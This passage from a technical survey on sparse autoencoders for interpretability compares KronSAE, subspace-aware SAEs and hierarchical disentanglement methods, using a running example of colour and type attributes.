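Latents also can't all be orthogonal when they outnumber dimensions. For 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions, the average squared cosine can't fall below about 0.0013, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.036. This unavoidable overlap is far below the 0.71 cosine of a merger.

### Latents made from pairs of factors

KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, builds an "all" gate into the encoder. It divides the dictionary into heads, and each head has two short lists of factors, called pre-latents. Every pair with one factor from each list produces a latent:

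f = √(p × q) if p and q are both above zero, and 0 otherwise

A TopK rule then keeps the strongest latents. If each of h heads has one list of m factors and another of n, the encoder computes h(m + n) factors and obtains hmn latents. For example, 1,024 heads, each with two lists of four factors, produce 16,384 latents from 8,192 factors.

A KronSAE head with ten types on one list and eight colours on the other would need only 18 encoder factors, one of them for "red". But only the 80 combined latents, such as "red dog" and "red car", have decoder directions, and ten of them contain red. KronSAE would therefore share "red" in the encoder but copy it in the decoder. Switching off the "red" factor would switch off the whole "red dog" latent, including the dog, rather than leave a dog of no particular colour. The strengths are also mixed, because making the dog signal four times as strong would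 double the activation of "red dog", including its red component.

A head could still represent "red" by itself, in one latent, by pairing it with a factor that is active on nearly every token, though the design does not require such a factor.

The design works better for joint parents. If "dog" and "cat" are on one list and "young" and "adult" are on the other, the pairs are puppies, kittens, adult dogs and adult cats. Each pair has its own decoder direction, so it can represent content that neither parent supplies.

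In experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, KronSAE reduced the encoder's computation by more than 40 per cent, while explained variance fell by less than 1 per cent. On Gemma, its variants tended to show less absorption than a TopK SAE and split features at a similar rate. Kurochkin and colleagues also found that KronSAE's latents were more specific and easier to interpret.

The factors themselves were much harder to interpret than the latents, and some had several distinct meanings, which counts against reading them as clean attribute values. Kurochkin and colleagues expect such mixtures because the encoder has fewer directions. They also found that when latents in a TopK SAE often fired together, the matching KronSAE latents tended to be in the same head. Colour and type are independent in the running example, so this tendency does little to put them in the same head.

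### One unit for a whole attribute

All the designs so far give a latent one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a different model of activations, in which each feature occupies a subspace and may have several dimensions:

h = V₁ a₁ + V₂ a₂ + …

The columns of V_i are orthogonal directions that span the subspace of feature i, and a_i gives the position within it. Only a few features are present at a time. The paper examines how many ordinary decoder directions it takes to reconstruct such a feature sparsely, and whether an L1 penalty favours a set of directions other than a basis.

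The L1 penalty in an ordinary SAE can favor storing the days of the week as seven separate points. If the days lie on a circle of radius 1, one latent per day reconstructs any of them with an L1 penalty of 1. Using the circle's two axes instead, with a separate latent for each end of an axis, gives an average penalty of about 1.27.

In the running example, a dictionary with one unit for each feature could have four units, one for each attribute, all active on every entity. If the values of each attribute form a simplex, type needs nine dimensions, colour seven, and size and sentiment two each, for a total of 20. "Red" would be a position in the colour unit, which any type could use, so it would need no copies. Because "red" would have no latent of its own, a researcher would have to find its position within the unit.

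Such units still leave an incentive to merge attributes, and they make merging easier. One unit for colour and size would need 7 + 2 = 9 dimensions, whereas an ordinary dictionary needs 8 × 3 = 24 latents for the combinations. If the penalty is the length of a_i, as in a group lasso, two attributes of strength 1 have a total penalty of 2 in separate units and 1.41 in one. Limiting the dimensions of each unit would discourage merging, but colour and sentiment need different limits.

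### Attributes that exist only in some categories

Some attributes need a gate because most things lack them. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, study such attributes with autoencoders that learn the factors behind simple data. They compare the representation to an on-screen form where choosing an option reveals further controls.

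The Spaceshapes dataset consists of small images of moons, stars and ships. Every shape has a horizontal and a vertical position. Moons also have a phase, stars have a degree of shine, and ships have an angle. Some ships have a jet, and only those ships have a jet length. Position belongs at the top of the hierarchy, where all three shapes share it, and phase belongs beneath "moon", so no attribute needs a copy. An inactive attribute is also distinct from one with a value of zero, so a medium-sized object whose size is encoded as zero can be told apart from something that has no size, such as Tuesday.

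Ross and Doshi-Velez infer the hierarchy from the data with an algorithm called MIMOSA. It compresses the data, finds the directions in which the data vary around each point, and groups neighbouring points with similar directions. Groups can have different numbers of dimensions. For example, images of ships with a jet vary in one more way than images of ships without one. The algorithm then links groups with fewer dimensions to the larger groups that enclose them. On one dataset of line segments, the groups were 99.8 per cent pure and covered 93.7 per cent of the training data, and the inferred hierarchy had no errors.

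A second algorithm, COFHAE, trains an autoencoder with this hierarchy and encourages attributes to be independent only among the examples where they are active. The earlier example of French nurses needed the same restriction, because an SAE that penalised any correlation between latents would treat profession and nationality as related.

However, each group in their hierarchy can have any number of continuous attributes but only one categorical attribute that leads to further groups, which is enough for Spaceshapes. In the running example, type and colour are both categorical, so if each choice leads to a new group, one attribute must be repeated beneath every value of the other. With colour beneath type, "red" appears ten times, although a continuous brightness attribute could be shared at the top. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest two possible extensions to their framework. Allowing several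 categorical attributes in a group would give "red" one place in the hierarchy. Allowing a DAG, in which an example follows several paths at once, could give "French" a single place beneath people, cities and wines.
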